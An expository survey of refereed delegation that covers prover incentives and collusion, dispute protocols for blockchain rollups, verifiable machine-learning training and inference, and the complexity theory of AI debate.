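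Honesty isn't always a prover's best reply to the other prover. If Alice expects Bob to send careless nonsense, she might win the dispute with nonsense too and earn 10 instead of 9. Kong and colleagues therefore prove the weaker result that honest work by both provers is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither gains by switching alone. Their proof holds even if the referee's verdict is arbitrary when both provers lie.

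They also criticize TrueBit, saying that in equilibrium its solvers should skip the work and report at random with a small probability. This matches the mixed strategy in the verifier's dilemma. However, their description of TrueBit omits the planted errors, which Teutsch and Reitwießner added to prevent this outcome, so the criticism applies better to systems that offer only a bounty.

### Collusion

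If one prover is assumed to be honest, the others can collude without changing the result. Collusion is a much bigger threat when all the provers work for money. Kong and colleagues let Alice and Bob talk freely, but assume that they can't make binding promises about money. If they could, each might put 20 into a contract that gives a betrayer's deposit to the other. Alice would then get 9 − 20 = −11 if she told the truth and 2 if she lied, so both would lie. Blockchains make such contracts easy to write, and Teutsch and Reitwießner expect that cartels whose members don't trust each other could use them.

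The mechanism also fails to hold down the client's costs if Alice and Bob are the same person. This person could send two matching honest reports, which means running the program once and collecting two fees, for a profit of 3. But sending one honest report and one false one wins the prize and raises the profit to 9. The client still gets the right result, but pays 10 instead of 4.

TrueBit's deposits prevent this kind of staged dispute. When a solver loses over an error that wasn't planted, the challengers get at most half the deposit and the rest goes into the jackpot fund. A solver who secretly challenges their own false result therefore loses at least half the deposit. If the challengers got all of it, the solver would only be moving money between their own accounts.

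Rational proofs avoid collusion between provers by using only one. Azar and Micali proposed them for problems such as counting how many true/false assignments to a formula's variables make it true. For example, a formula with three variables might be true under 5 of its 8 assignments. The prover reports a fraction *p* of assignments that work. The client tries one random assignment, sets *y* = 1 if it works and *y* = 0 if it doesn't, and pays, say, 1 − (*y* − *p*)². The average payment is highest when the prover reports the true fraction, at 0.766 for 5/8 compared with 0.750 for 6/8. A prover that wants to earn the most therefore reports 5/8, even though the client checks only one assignment.

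This payment scheme works if the prover already has the exact answer. With 100 variables, miscounting by one assignment lowers the average payment by only 2<sup>−200</sup>, while getting the count right could take an enormous amount of computation. Kong and colleagues point out that most incentive analyses in this line of work ignore the cost of computing.

### A blockchain as referee

A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together. Programs on it, called smart contracts, can hold money, and they run reliably because all the computers repeat every step. That also makes them slow and expensive, so an optimistic rollup does most of its computing elsewhere. Someone posts a claim about the result to the blockchain, backed by a deposit, and the claim stands unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period, usually about a week. In a dispute, a smart contract acts as the referee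 and runs the bisection. The contract also holds the users' money, so anyone whose false claim is accepted could withdraw other people's money.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had a fixed group of servers, whereas a rollup, as Ye and colleagues describe, lets anyone take part in the hope that at least one participant is honest. This lets an attacker open as many accounts as it can pay for. The attacker may also be able to keep the honest party's messages off the blockchain for a while. Teutsch and Reitwießner assumed this wouldn't happen on Ethereum. Later designers assume an attacker can block messages for up to a week in total, which is why the challenge period is so long.

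Arbitrum, a rollup built on a 2018 design, began operating in 2020. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with its first dispute protocol. Each side had a clock that ran only during its own turns, as in chess, and each clock started with a full challenge period, so a dispute could last two challenge periods. If every party could dispute with all its opponents at once, 5 honest parties and 100 dishonest ones would have 500 disputes. Arbitrum instead allowed each party one dispute at a time.

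This made a delay attack possible. An attacker with *N* accounts backs a false claim with one of them and the true claim with the rest, then arranges for the false claim's account to face all of these accomplices before it faces an honest party. Each accomplice plays as slowly as possible and loses on purpose. The true claim still wins, but the delay is about 2*N* challenge periods, so ten accounts can hold up a result for about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only a fixed list of validators take part, a little over ten parties with established reputations.

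Refereed tournaments block this attack because a commitment to the entire trace stops anyone from joining the honest team and losing on purpose. Nehab and Teixeira's test against 300 dishonest provers took about two hours, but it didn't have to allow for censorship. If each of its nine rounds had to allow a week for censorship, the tournament could take more than two months.

Alvarez and colleagues estimate that eight false claims could delay a simple tournament by five weeks and a two-level version, which requires less hashing from the provers, by 16 weeks. With three levels, four false claims could cause a delay of 27 weeks. These estimates come from a competitor, Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum and employs the BoLD team. The team also had to fill in some details of the multi-level tournament itself. But in *Dave*, written with Coutinho de Paula, Nehab and Teixeira also describe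 the delays of their earlier protocol as large.

BoLD also has the parties commit to the whole trace, but it runs all the disputes at once. Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival claim contests it, and a claim wins once its timer has run for long enough. Honest parties stop the timers of false claims by answering them promptly. The protocol takes at most two challenge periods, however many false claims there are. But the honest side has to answer every false claim, so its costs grow in proportion to the number of false claims, rather than to the logarithm of that number as in a tournament.

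*Dave* returns to tournaments with one main change. A claim that loses because its defender missed a deadline stays in the tournament until it has lost too often for censorship to be the cause, so the protocol doesn't need to allow for a week of censorship in every round. An honest party typically plays one, three or seven matches at a time, and Nehab and colleagues expect disputes to end within two to five periods for any realistic number of false claims.

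| Protocol | Disputes the honest side fights | Longest delay with eight false claims or accounts | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBit | An honest solver faces each challenger in turn | Grows with the number of challengers | More than the expected jackpot plus the cost of a dispute |
| Arbitrum's first protocol | One at a time per party | About 16 weeks | One from every honest party |
| Tournament, one level | One per round, four rounds | 5 weeks | One for the whole team |
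| BoLD | All at once | 2 weeks | 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH at three levels |
| *Dave* | One, three or seven at a time | 2 to 5 weeks | One small deposit for the whole team |

### What the deposits buy

BoLD's deposits are in ether (ETH). Posting a claim requires 3,600 ETH, about $9.2 million at the late-2024 price Arbitrum uses. A party needs the other two deposits, about $1.4 million and $200,000, when a dispute moves to smaller groups of steps. One purpose of the deposits is to make an attacker pay for delaying everybody's withdrawals. Arbitrum held about $3.4 billion of its users' money in October 2024, and at an interest rate of 5%, delaying all of it for a week would cost users $3.27 million.

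The ratio between the deposits at different levels also matters, because each deposit an attacker makes at one level can force the honest side to make one at the level below. Arbitrum set the deposit at each level at roughly six or seven times the next one down, so that an attacker spends $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need. Raising the ratio to 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion, to open a challenge.

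A defender gets the deposit back after winning, but has to raise the money in time. If an attacker were willing to lose $1 billion, the honest side would have to raise about $155 million within days. Arbitrum provides a contract in which strangers can pool their money safely, and it argues that people with funds on the rollup have good reason to contribute. Optimism, another large rollup, requires a deposit for every move, and *Dave* puts the defenders' burden there at 51% of the attacker's spending. An honest party that runs out of money can't defend the right result, so Nehab and colleagues define "one honest player" as a certain amount of resources instead of a person.

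An attacker might find it cheaper to buy time by censoring the defenders' transactions than to outspend the defenders. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) analyzes this attack on BoLD. A challenge period lasts about 50,000 blocks, and the producers of about 1,000 of them use default software to choose transactions. An honest party needs at most about 60 transactions in a whole challenge, and about that many would fit in a single block. An attacker who kept enough of those transactions out could steal about $10 billion, so it could afford very large bribes.

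Bitcoin makes these protocols harder to run because its scripts can't schedule new disputes according to how earlier ones turned out. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), an honest claimant fights disputes in rounds that roughly double in size, and uses the money won in each round to pay for the next. Starting with one dispute, the claimant could face 1,023 challengers in ten rounds without putting up more than the initial deposit.

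None of these deposits pays anyone to check results when there is no attack. Arbitrum's nodes check every claim by default, but the protocol doesn't reward them. Arbitrum acknowledges the verifier's dilemma and cites its own developers' research, which found that without a reward for checking, the only equilibrium is mixed. It suggests that future versions might include "attention challenges", which would reward validators for showing that they had checked the claims.

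### Rollups in 2025 and 2026

Optimism opened its disputes to the public first. It began letting any Ethereum account challenge a claim on 10 June 2024, according to the security company Hacken. The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization* reported that Optimism's Security Council could still return control of the system to approved parties if something failed. Digital Money Box's *Optimism Foundation reverts to permissioned fraud proofs, announces hard fork* reported that the Optimism Foundation later did this temporarily and announced a network upgrade. In April 2026 Optimism released important security fixes for the program that challenges false claims and told everyone running it to upgrade.

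BoLD went live on Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum network, on 12 February 2025, according to Arbitrum. Anyone can now post a claim or challenge one there. L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups, still listed the network as using interactive disputes in December 2025. Arbitrum doesn't endorse open participation on other networks that use its software, because it chose and tested the deposits and time limits only for Arbitrum One. The ratio of 6.46 and the two-week limit are calculations, not measurements from real attacks.

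Some rollups have a dispute process in name only. In August 2026, L2BEAT described one where only the single party that posts claims could dispute them, so an honest outsider who noticed a false claim could not challenge it.

Even where anyone can take part, one honest validator can't protect users from whoever controls the referee. Ye and colleagues point out that Arbitrum and Optimism tie their referees to one compiled program, so every update to that program requires a change to the referee's contract. The people who approve updates could approve a faulty or malicious one, and honest validators would then have to defend its results. Specular's referee needs to change only when the rules it enforces change.

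Base, the rollup that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started, has stopped relying on bisection. When The Defiant's *Base Pushes Toward Final L2 Stage with First Independent Upgrade* reported the plan in 2026, Base was the second-largest rollup by the value it held. Base said it made the change because withdrawals took at least seven days and because somebody had to challenge every false claim, so a false one could become final if the challengers ran out of money.

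Base's new system was live by 21 May 2026, according to The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization*. It accepts two kinds of proof. One comes from a secure area of a processor, and the other is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the blockchain verify a long computation with little work. If both proofs agree, withdrawals can take as little as a day. With only one, Base still leaves time for a dispute, which it later cut from seven days to five.

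Optimism may be moving in the same direction. On 3 December 2026 it released tools for settling disputes with zero-knowledge proofs, though Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) notes that the release doesn't establish any change to withdrawals on Optimism's main network.

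## Refereed delegation of machine-learning computations

Bisection needs a deterministic program, and rollups get one by running everything on a virtual machine. Neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose results can vary from one type of chip to another, and running the networks on a virtual machine would make them far too slow. *Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an average slowdown of 620 times for three image-recognition networks. A referee therefore needs a way to settle disputes over ordinary GPU programs without rejecting honest provers.

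### Why honest provers get different results

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so a computer has to round after most additions. The 32-bit format, FP32, has 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that. Let *a* = 16,777,216 and *b* = *c* = 1:

- For (*a* + *b*) + *c*, the computer first rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. Adding *c* has the same effect, so the result is 16,777,216.
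- For *a* + (*b* + *c*), the computer first gets 2, and the result is 16,777,218.

Both answers follow IEEE-754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard specifies how to round each operation, but not the order in which a program should add up a list.

A GPU adds up a long list of numbers by splitting it among many threads and combining their partial sums. Chips with different numbers of cores split the list differently, and delays in reading memory can change the order of addition. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. The weights matched exactly between runs on the same type of GPU but differed across types, and the gap grew during training.

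A client could require all provers to use the same type of GPU, but it would then have fewer provers to choose from, and the referee would also need access to that type of GPU.

### How Verde settles a dispute

Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, assumes for now that honest runs match to the last bit. It narrows a dispute first to one training step and then to one operator within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. A training step has a forward pass that computes the network's output, a backward pass that computes how to change each weight, and an update of the weights and the optimizer's running values.

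Hashing the weights and optimizer values of Llama-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, takes about 15 seconds, which is too long to do after every step. Verde's provers therefore save only *N* checkpoints at first and add finer ones if there is a dispute. With *N* = 100 and a million training steps, the protocol goes as follows:

1. During training, each prover saves and hashes a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. If the final hashes differ, both provers send the referee all 100 hashes.
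2. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they differ. Both provers return to the checkpoint before it, rerun the next 10,000 steps and send a hash for every hundredth step.
3. The referee again finds the first difference. The provers rerun those 100 steps and send a hash for each one, which shows the referee the first training step on which they diverge.
4. The provers rerun that step and write a record for every operator. The record gives the type of operator, its connections to other operators, and the hashes of the tensors (arrays of numbers) that go in and come out. Each prover sends the hashes of its records in a fixed order.
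5. The referee finds the first record on which the provers differ and asks both to reveal it.

In Verde, a checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the operator records of the latest step. The referee can therefore check in step 5 that each prover's records match the hash it gave earlier, which prevents a prover from changing its records between the two phases.

What the referee does next depends on how the two records differ:

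- If they show different operators or connections, for example because a prover skipped a layer, the referee compares them with the network that the client specified.
- If they show different inputs, the referee checks where the input came from. For a weight or a piece of training data, it asks for a Merkle proof, which only the honest prover can supply. For the output of an earlier operator, it looks at that operator's record, which both provers have already agreed on.
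- If only the outputs differ, the referee runs the operator on the agreed inputs.

Only the last of these requires the referee to do any of the network's arithmetic. Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model. The referee can also have the provers split a large multiplication into smaller ones that need only dozens of megabytes each.

In the example, the provers rerun 10,000 + 100 + 1 steps, or about 1% of the training. In general, they rerun a fraction 1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ and so on of the training, which adds up to 1/(*N* − 1). This is under 6% with 20 checkpoints per level and under 1.1% with 100.

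Arun and colleagues estimate that storing 20 checkpoints of Llama-8B takes a few hundred gigabytes and storing 100 takes a few terabytes, but they count only the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two more numbers for each weight, and a prover needs these to restart training. With them, 20 checkpoints take about 1.9 terabytes and 100 take about 9.6.

Verde builds on Agatha, in which Zheng and colleagues moved disputes from processor instructions to the operators of a neural network. Agatha's provers narrow the dispute further, to a single addition or multiplication, so that a smart contract can check it. Agatha handles inference (running a trained model) but not training.

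### Fixing the order of operations

To make honest runs match, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of operators that always add numbers in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. The GPU's threads can work on different entries at the same time, because the entries don't affect each other, but RepOps adds the terms of each entry one after another. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential.

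This leaves part of the GPU idle. The table shows how much longer programs take with RepOps than with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on the same GPU. DistilBERT is a small language model with 66 million parameters. For Llama-8B, the training task is LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
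|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | T4 (16 GB) | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100 (40 GB) | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% |

A fixed order slows multiplication more for small matrices, which have fewer entries to compute in parallel. Multiplying matrices with 256 rows and columns takes about three times as long as usual, while multiplying large ones takes 30% to 70% longer, depending on the GPU. Arun and colleagues also attribute DistilBERT's high figures to operators they hadn't optimized, and the T4's results on Llama-1B to its small memory.

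When a client hires two provers, both incur this overhead. Training Llama-1B on two A100s therefore takes about 3.3 times (2 × 1.67) the computation of one ordinary run. On two T4s, it takes about 9.5 times the computation of an ordinary run.

These figures probably understate the overhead in practice, because both RepOps and the PyTorch baseline ran in FP32. Developers usually train large models in 16-bit formats, which need less memory and computation. Fixing the order of operations would work at lower precision too, but RepOps also needs chips that round the same way, and fewer GPUs follow the standard for 16-bit numbers than for FP32. FP32 also takes so much memory that Arun and colleagues couldn't fully train Llama-8B on their largest GPU.

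RepOps also supports only one GPU per prover. Companies train large models on many GPUs, which constantly add their results together. Making these sums reproducible requires fixing how the GPUs divide the work and the order in which they combine their results, which Arun and colleagues leave to future work. Verde's search would scale to a large training run, but it depends on RepOps, which could not yet handle one in early 2025.

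Zheng and colleagues also fix the order of additions, and they measured only 3.0% extra running time. However, they tested much smaller networks, and only for inference.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues let the order of additions vary. Their provers compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. A different order usually changes only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding removes the difference.

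Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two neighboring numbers in the shorter format. In the paper's example, 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 are added in 32 bits and the sum is rounded to 16 bits. The result is 23.390625 in that order and 23.375 if 0.2 is added second. The exact sum is only 0.0000007 above the midpoint between those two results, so a tiny error in the 32-bit sum determines which way it rounds.

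The prover that trains the model therefore logs which way it rounded each value that was close to a midpoint. A second prover, the auditor, repeats the training and copies these choices wherever it would have rounded the other way. With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on all three types of GPU for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

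The log for GPT-2 takes up about 18 megabytes per step, so a million steps would produce 18 terabytes. Almost all of it is unnecessary, since the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step. In these tests, coarser rounding made the GPUs agree without any corrections.

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra bits. They also point out that the method requires higher precision than the finished model needs, while most developers want lower precision. They list the 18 megabytes as another drawback, but wrongly attribute it to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

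A dishonest trainer could also use the log to influence the result. If it knows which GPU the auditor has, it can look for values that could round either way. With 20 such values, it can choose among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, slightly different models. All of them come from the right data and settings, so the trainer can't add a backdoor of its own design, but it can pick the model it likes best. Srivastava and colleagues think the danger is small, because rounding changes a model much less than shuffling its training data does, but they haven't ruled it out.

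### Accepting results within a tolerance

The provers can also keep their usual software if the referee ignores small differences between their results. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents such a protocol. One prover posts a result, and a challenger who reruns the model can dispute it if the two results differ by more than rounding can explain. The two then narrow the dispute to a single operator.

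The tolerance at that operator can come from a mathematical bound on rounding errors. When a computer adds *n* numbers one after another, the error is at most about (*n* − 1)*u* times the sum of their absolute values, where *u* is 2<sup>−24</sup> for FP32. For 4,096 numbers that are each 1 or −1, the bound is about 1.0, even if the true sum is close to zero. Rounding errors mostly cancel, so Yao and colleagues prefer a probabilistic bound that grows with √*n*. In this example it is about 0.06, and it holds with probability at least 99.93% if the errors are independent.

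In practice, results from different GPUs differ by less than the mathematical bounds allow. Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on several GPUs, recorded the largest differences for each operator and multiplied them by three to set thresholds. For language models, these thresholds are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical bounds.

To find out what a cheat could hide, they wrote an attack that adds small errors throughout a network, each within the tolerance, to change its answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The ranges cover the wrong answers it aimed for, from the most to the least plausible.

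| Tolerance | BERT-large (text classification) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (next word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The measured thresholds also caused no false alarms in tests on a thousand honest runs per model. This particular attack failed, but a better one might succeed.

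The protocol also needs more than one honest party to enforce the measured thresholds. If a result breaks the mathematical bound, the challenger can prove it. If the result is within the bound but outside the measured threshold, a committee reruns the operator and votes, and most of its members must be honest. A careful cheat would aim for this range, where the client loses refereed delegation's guarantee that one honest party is enough.

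A dishonest provider may also want to save money by skipping work without changing the answer. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) measured how much work a provider could skip without exceeding normal rounding error. A language model gives each earlier word in a text a weight, and many of these weights are so small that leaving out the words makes no visible difference. A provider that knew in advance which words to leave out could skip 12–15% of the computation on a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 34–55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one more intermediate value reduces these shares to 6–8% and 19–37%.

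Tolerances are harder to apply to training. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing saved training states first and then the operators within a step, but they tested only inference. Srivastava and colleagues found that honest runs drift apart over time, so a fixed tolerance for whole checkpoints would eventually reject honest provers. If the referee instead checks each step from the prover's own previous state, a cheating prover could push the weights slightly in the same direction every time. Nobody has measured how much this could change the weights over a million steps.

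The protocol slowed Qwen3-8B inference by 0.3%, and a challenger's work in a dispute was 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

### The cost of cryptographic proofs in 2026

In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving inference takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as the inference itself. That figure has since fallen to less than a hundred times.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. That is 50 times as long as the same computation takes without a proof on Sable's own software, and about 90 times as long as it takes on a fast commercial-style server. Anthropic released another system, FlashProve, in November 2026 with *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources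 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times.

These proofs avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and behaves somewhat differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time and is somewhat worse at predicting text. For two other models, Solberg found that the whole-number versions scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

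Song instead proves claims about the original floating-point model by checking a random sample of its computation within rounding tolerances. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the tokens would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Proofs of training still require far more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a short run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one GPU. Much of the overhead comes from accounting for every intermediate value. For a single step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the work on them take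 up 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, so the proof fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

An auditor can ask for a proof about the finished model instead of a proof of every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that the model performs as well as its trainer claims on inputs the auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues report that this proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of input, however long the training was. That figure is the sum of measurements of single operators, not a timing of a complete proof. A model with a hidden backdoor could also pass, since the audit covers only the chosen inputs.

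The table below compares the total work with one ordinary run. The figures come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Total work | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Verde and RepOps, Llama-1B on A100s | About 3.2 times for inference, 3.3 for training | One of two provers |
| Rounding log, GPT-2 and ResNet-50 | 2.5 to 3.1 times for training | The auditor |
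| TAO, inference | About 2 times with one challenger, more in a dispute | One challenger and most of the committee |
| Sable and FlashProve, inference | 41 to 95 times | Nobody |
| Proof of LoRA fine-tuning | About 1,000 times | Nobody |

Refereed delegation needs a second party that has the model, so the choice between it and a cryptographic proof doesn't always depend on cost. Song points out that a company selling access to a secret model has no independent replica to check it against, so its customers would need a proof. A client that trains its own model on rented computers doesn't have this problem, and a proof would cost it about 300 times as much as hiring two provers.

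## What competing provers can prove, and in how few rounds

Bisection can settle a dispute over any program that the provers can run, but it needs an extra round each time the program doubles in length, and it relies on a hash function that nobody can break. Theorists also study competing provers with unlimited computing power and a referee limited to polynomial time, often without cryptography. In this setting, the questions the referee can settle depend on the number of rounds and on whether the provers can see each other's messages.

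### A game in which both sides see everything

Consider the formula

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*).

It is true exactly when there is a value of *x* such that, for every value of *y*, some value of *z* makes all three brackets true. Each variable is either true or false. The statement can be played as a game in which the yes-player chooses *x*, then the no-player chooses *y*, then the yes-player chooses *z*. The yes-player wins if all three brackets are true.

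The yes-player can always win by making *x* true and then giving *z* the opposite value to *y*, so the formula is true. The order of the moves matters, because if the yes-player had to choose *z* before the no-player chose *y*, the no-player could give *y* the same value as *z*, and one of the last two brackets would fail. The formula ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y* with the same brackets is therefore false.

With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to fill in the values, far too many for the referee to check. A single game takes only 100 moves, after which the referee puts the chosen values into the formula. If both players play perfectly, the player who was right about the formula wins.

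Games of this kind capture exactly the class PSPACE. A computer with little memory can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn. It stores only the current line and which alternatives it has already tried, so a game of 100 moves takes about 100 entries. The search takes extremely long, but PSPACE limits only memory.

In the other direction, any computation with little memory can be turned into a game. A program with *s* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*s*</sup> states, so if it halts, it does so within 2<sup>*s*</sup> steps. The yes-player claims that the program gets from its starting state to the answer "yes" in that many steps, and writes down the state at the midpoint. The no-player picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this on that half. After *s* exchanges there is one step left, and the referee checks it. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false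 whatever midpoint state the yes-player gives, so the no-player always has a false half to pick.

This is bisection, except that one player supplies the midpoints and the other chooses between the halves. The players don't need hashes because a state of *s* bits is short enough to write out. If the computation uses 1,000 bits of memory, they can settle a dispute over 2<sup>1000</sup> steps in 1,000 exchanges.

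Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved the general result in *Alternation* (1981). They started from the nondeterministic machine, a theoretical computer that can branch into several continuations and accepts if at least one of them accepts. They added steps at which every continuation has to accept. The first kind of step corresponds to a move by the yes-player and the second to a move by the no-player. They proved that these alternating machines, given polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. The time an alternating machine needs and the memory an ordinary machine needs differ by at most a squaring. In the midpoint game, the square arises because the yes-player writes *s* bits in each of *s* exchanges.

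Chandra and colleagues also showed that alternating machines with polynomial memory and no time limit solve exactly the problems in EXP. These include games without a move limit, such as chess on large boards, which can last too long for a polynomial-time referee to follow.

### The PSPACE theorem for debate

The best-known theorem about AI debate is the same result in other words. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and names the winner. Their theorem is:

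*For every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer.*

The proof uses a polynomial-time procedure that turns any PSPACE question into a quantified formula like the one above, which is true exactly when the answer is yes. One debater, Alice, sets the ∃ variables and the other, Bob, sets the ∀ variables. *H* then evaluates the formula with those values. Alice has a winning strategy if the quantified formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false.

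Debate with such a judge can't decide problems outside PSPACE either, because a computer with polynomial memory can run through all possible debates one at a time and apply *H* to each.

The number of statements determines which problems the judge can settle. With none, the judge can settle only problems in P. With one statement from Alice, it can settle problems in NP, because she can supply a solution for it to check. If Bob may then reply, it can settle problems in Σ<sub>2</sub>P, and each further statement adds one level of the polynomial hierarchy. For PSPACE, the judge needs a number of statements that grows with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, NP to reinforcement learning and the higher classes to training by playing games. Sudan's *Advanced Complexity Theory* (2003) had already used political candidates to teach the same progression,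 with silent candidates for P, a fixed statement for NP and a full debate for PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are only 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The debate could go as follows:

1. Alice says that 4 of them are below 8, which is true. This commits her to 3 primes from 8 to 15, where there are only 2, so Bob picks that half.
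2. She says that there is 1 prime from 8 to 11, which is also true. She is now committed to 2 from 12 to 15, and Bob picks that range.
3. She says that there is 1 prime among 12 and 13, which leaves 1 among 14 and 15. Bob picks the last two numbers.
4. She admits that 14 isn't prime, so she has to say that 15 is. The judge checks 15 and finds that it is 3 × 5.

Alice can choose where to put the error, but she can't get rid of it, because the two halves must add up to the total she gave. Counting the primes of up to 100 bits would take about 100 exchanges, while the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2<sup>50</sup> steps.

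The example also shows how capable the debaters must be for the theorem to apply. An honest Bob must know which of Alice's counts is false, which could mean counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They take the theorem as a reason to hope that the debaters' abilities, not the judge's, will limit what debate can do.

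One prover is enough to reach PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) surveys several variants of the public game that all give this class. In one, the no-player tosses coins. Another adds the requirement that the yes-player must win at least two-thirds of the time when the answer is yes and at most a third of the time when it is no. This second variant is an interactive proof, with one prover and a referee who asks random questions. The version with competing provers is much simpler. Its referee needs no coin tosses or algebra, and never makes a mistake if the side with the correct answer plays well.

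### How much of the debate the referee reads

A debate with polynomially many statements can still be too long to read. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that, for every problem in PSPACE, a referee can judge the debate by reading only a small part of it, if the debaters use the right format. For a question of length *n*, the referee tosses O(log *n*) coins, which is enough to choose random places in a debate of polynomial length, and reads a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is.

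If the yes-player is right and plays well, the referee always accepts. If the yes-player is wrong, the referee accepts with probability at most one half against a good opponent. Sampling the same debate 20 times with fresh coin flips reduces this bound to about one in a million.

An ordinary transcript wouldn't allow this, because a player could misquote one bit of an opponent's long statement, and a referee who read a few random bits would almost certainly miss it. The players therefore write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over much of the text. In one code that Condon and colleagues use, each bit of the encoded text is the sum, modulo 2, of a different selection of the original bits. The three bits 101 become 01011010, and 100 becomes 00001111, so changing one of the three original bits changes four of the eight encoded bits.

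In the last turn, the yes-player adds a proof that an ordinary referee, reading the whole debate, would have ruled in its favour. If the no-player wrote something that isn't properly encoded, the proof can show that instead. The proof's format lets a reader check it by looking at a few random bits. Condon and colleagues took this format from earlier work on probabilistically checkable proofs, which gives the same kind of guarantee for problems in NP.

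These encodings would be hard for a person to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge must read when the debaters write plain statements and the judge tosses no coins. They are interested in this number because human time is expensive. Their method for a Boolean circuit is a form of cross-examination:

1. Alice, who argues that the circuit's output is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
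2. Bob either accepts this or points to one gate. If Alice is wrong, there must be a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, unless she has written 1 for the output itself.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the value of that gate and its two inputs.

For a circuit with *s* gates, the pointer takes log₂ *s* bits and the values take three more. That makes 23 bits to read for a circuit of about a million gates and 43 for one of a trillion, although Alice has to write a trillion values in the second case.

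The method also reduces how much the judge must read in other debates. Suppose a judge would normally read a long debate and spend polynomial time working out who won. Alice can write out that working, Bob can point to a mistake in it, and a new judge can check that one place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself.

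The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on those before it, follows a decision tree with fewer than 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> branching points, so the verdict depends on fewer than 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> different bits. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, *ℓ* must be at least about log₂ *n*.

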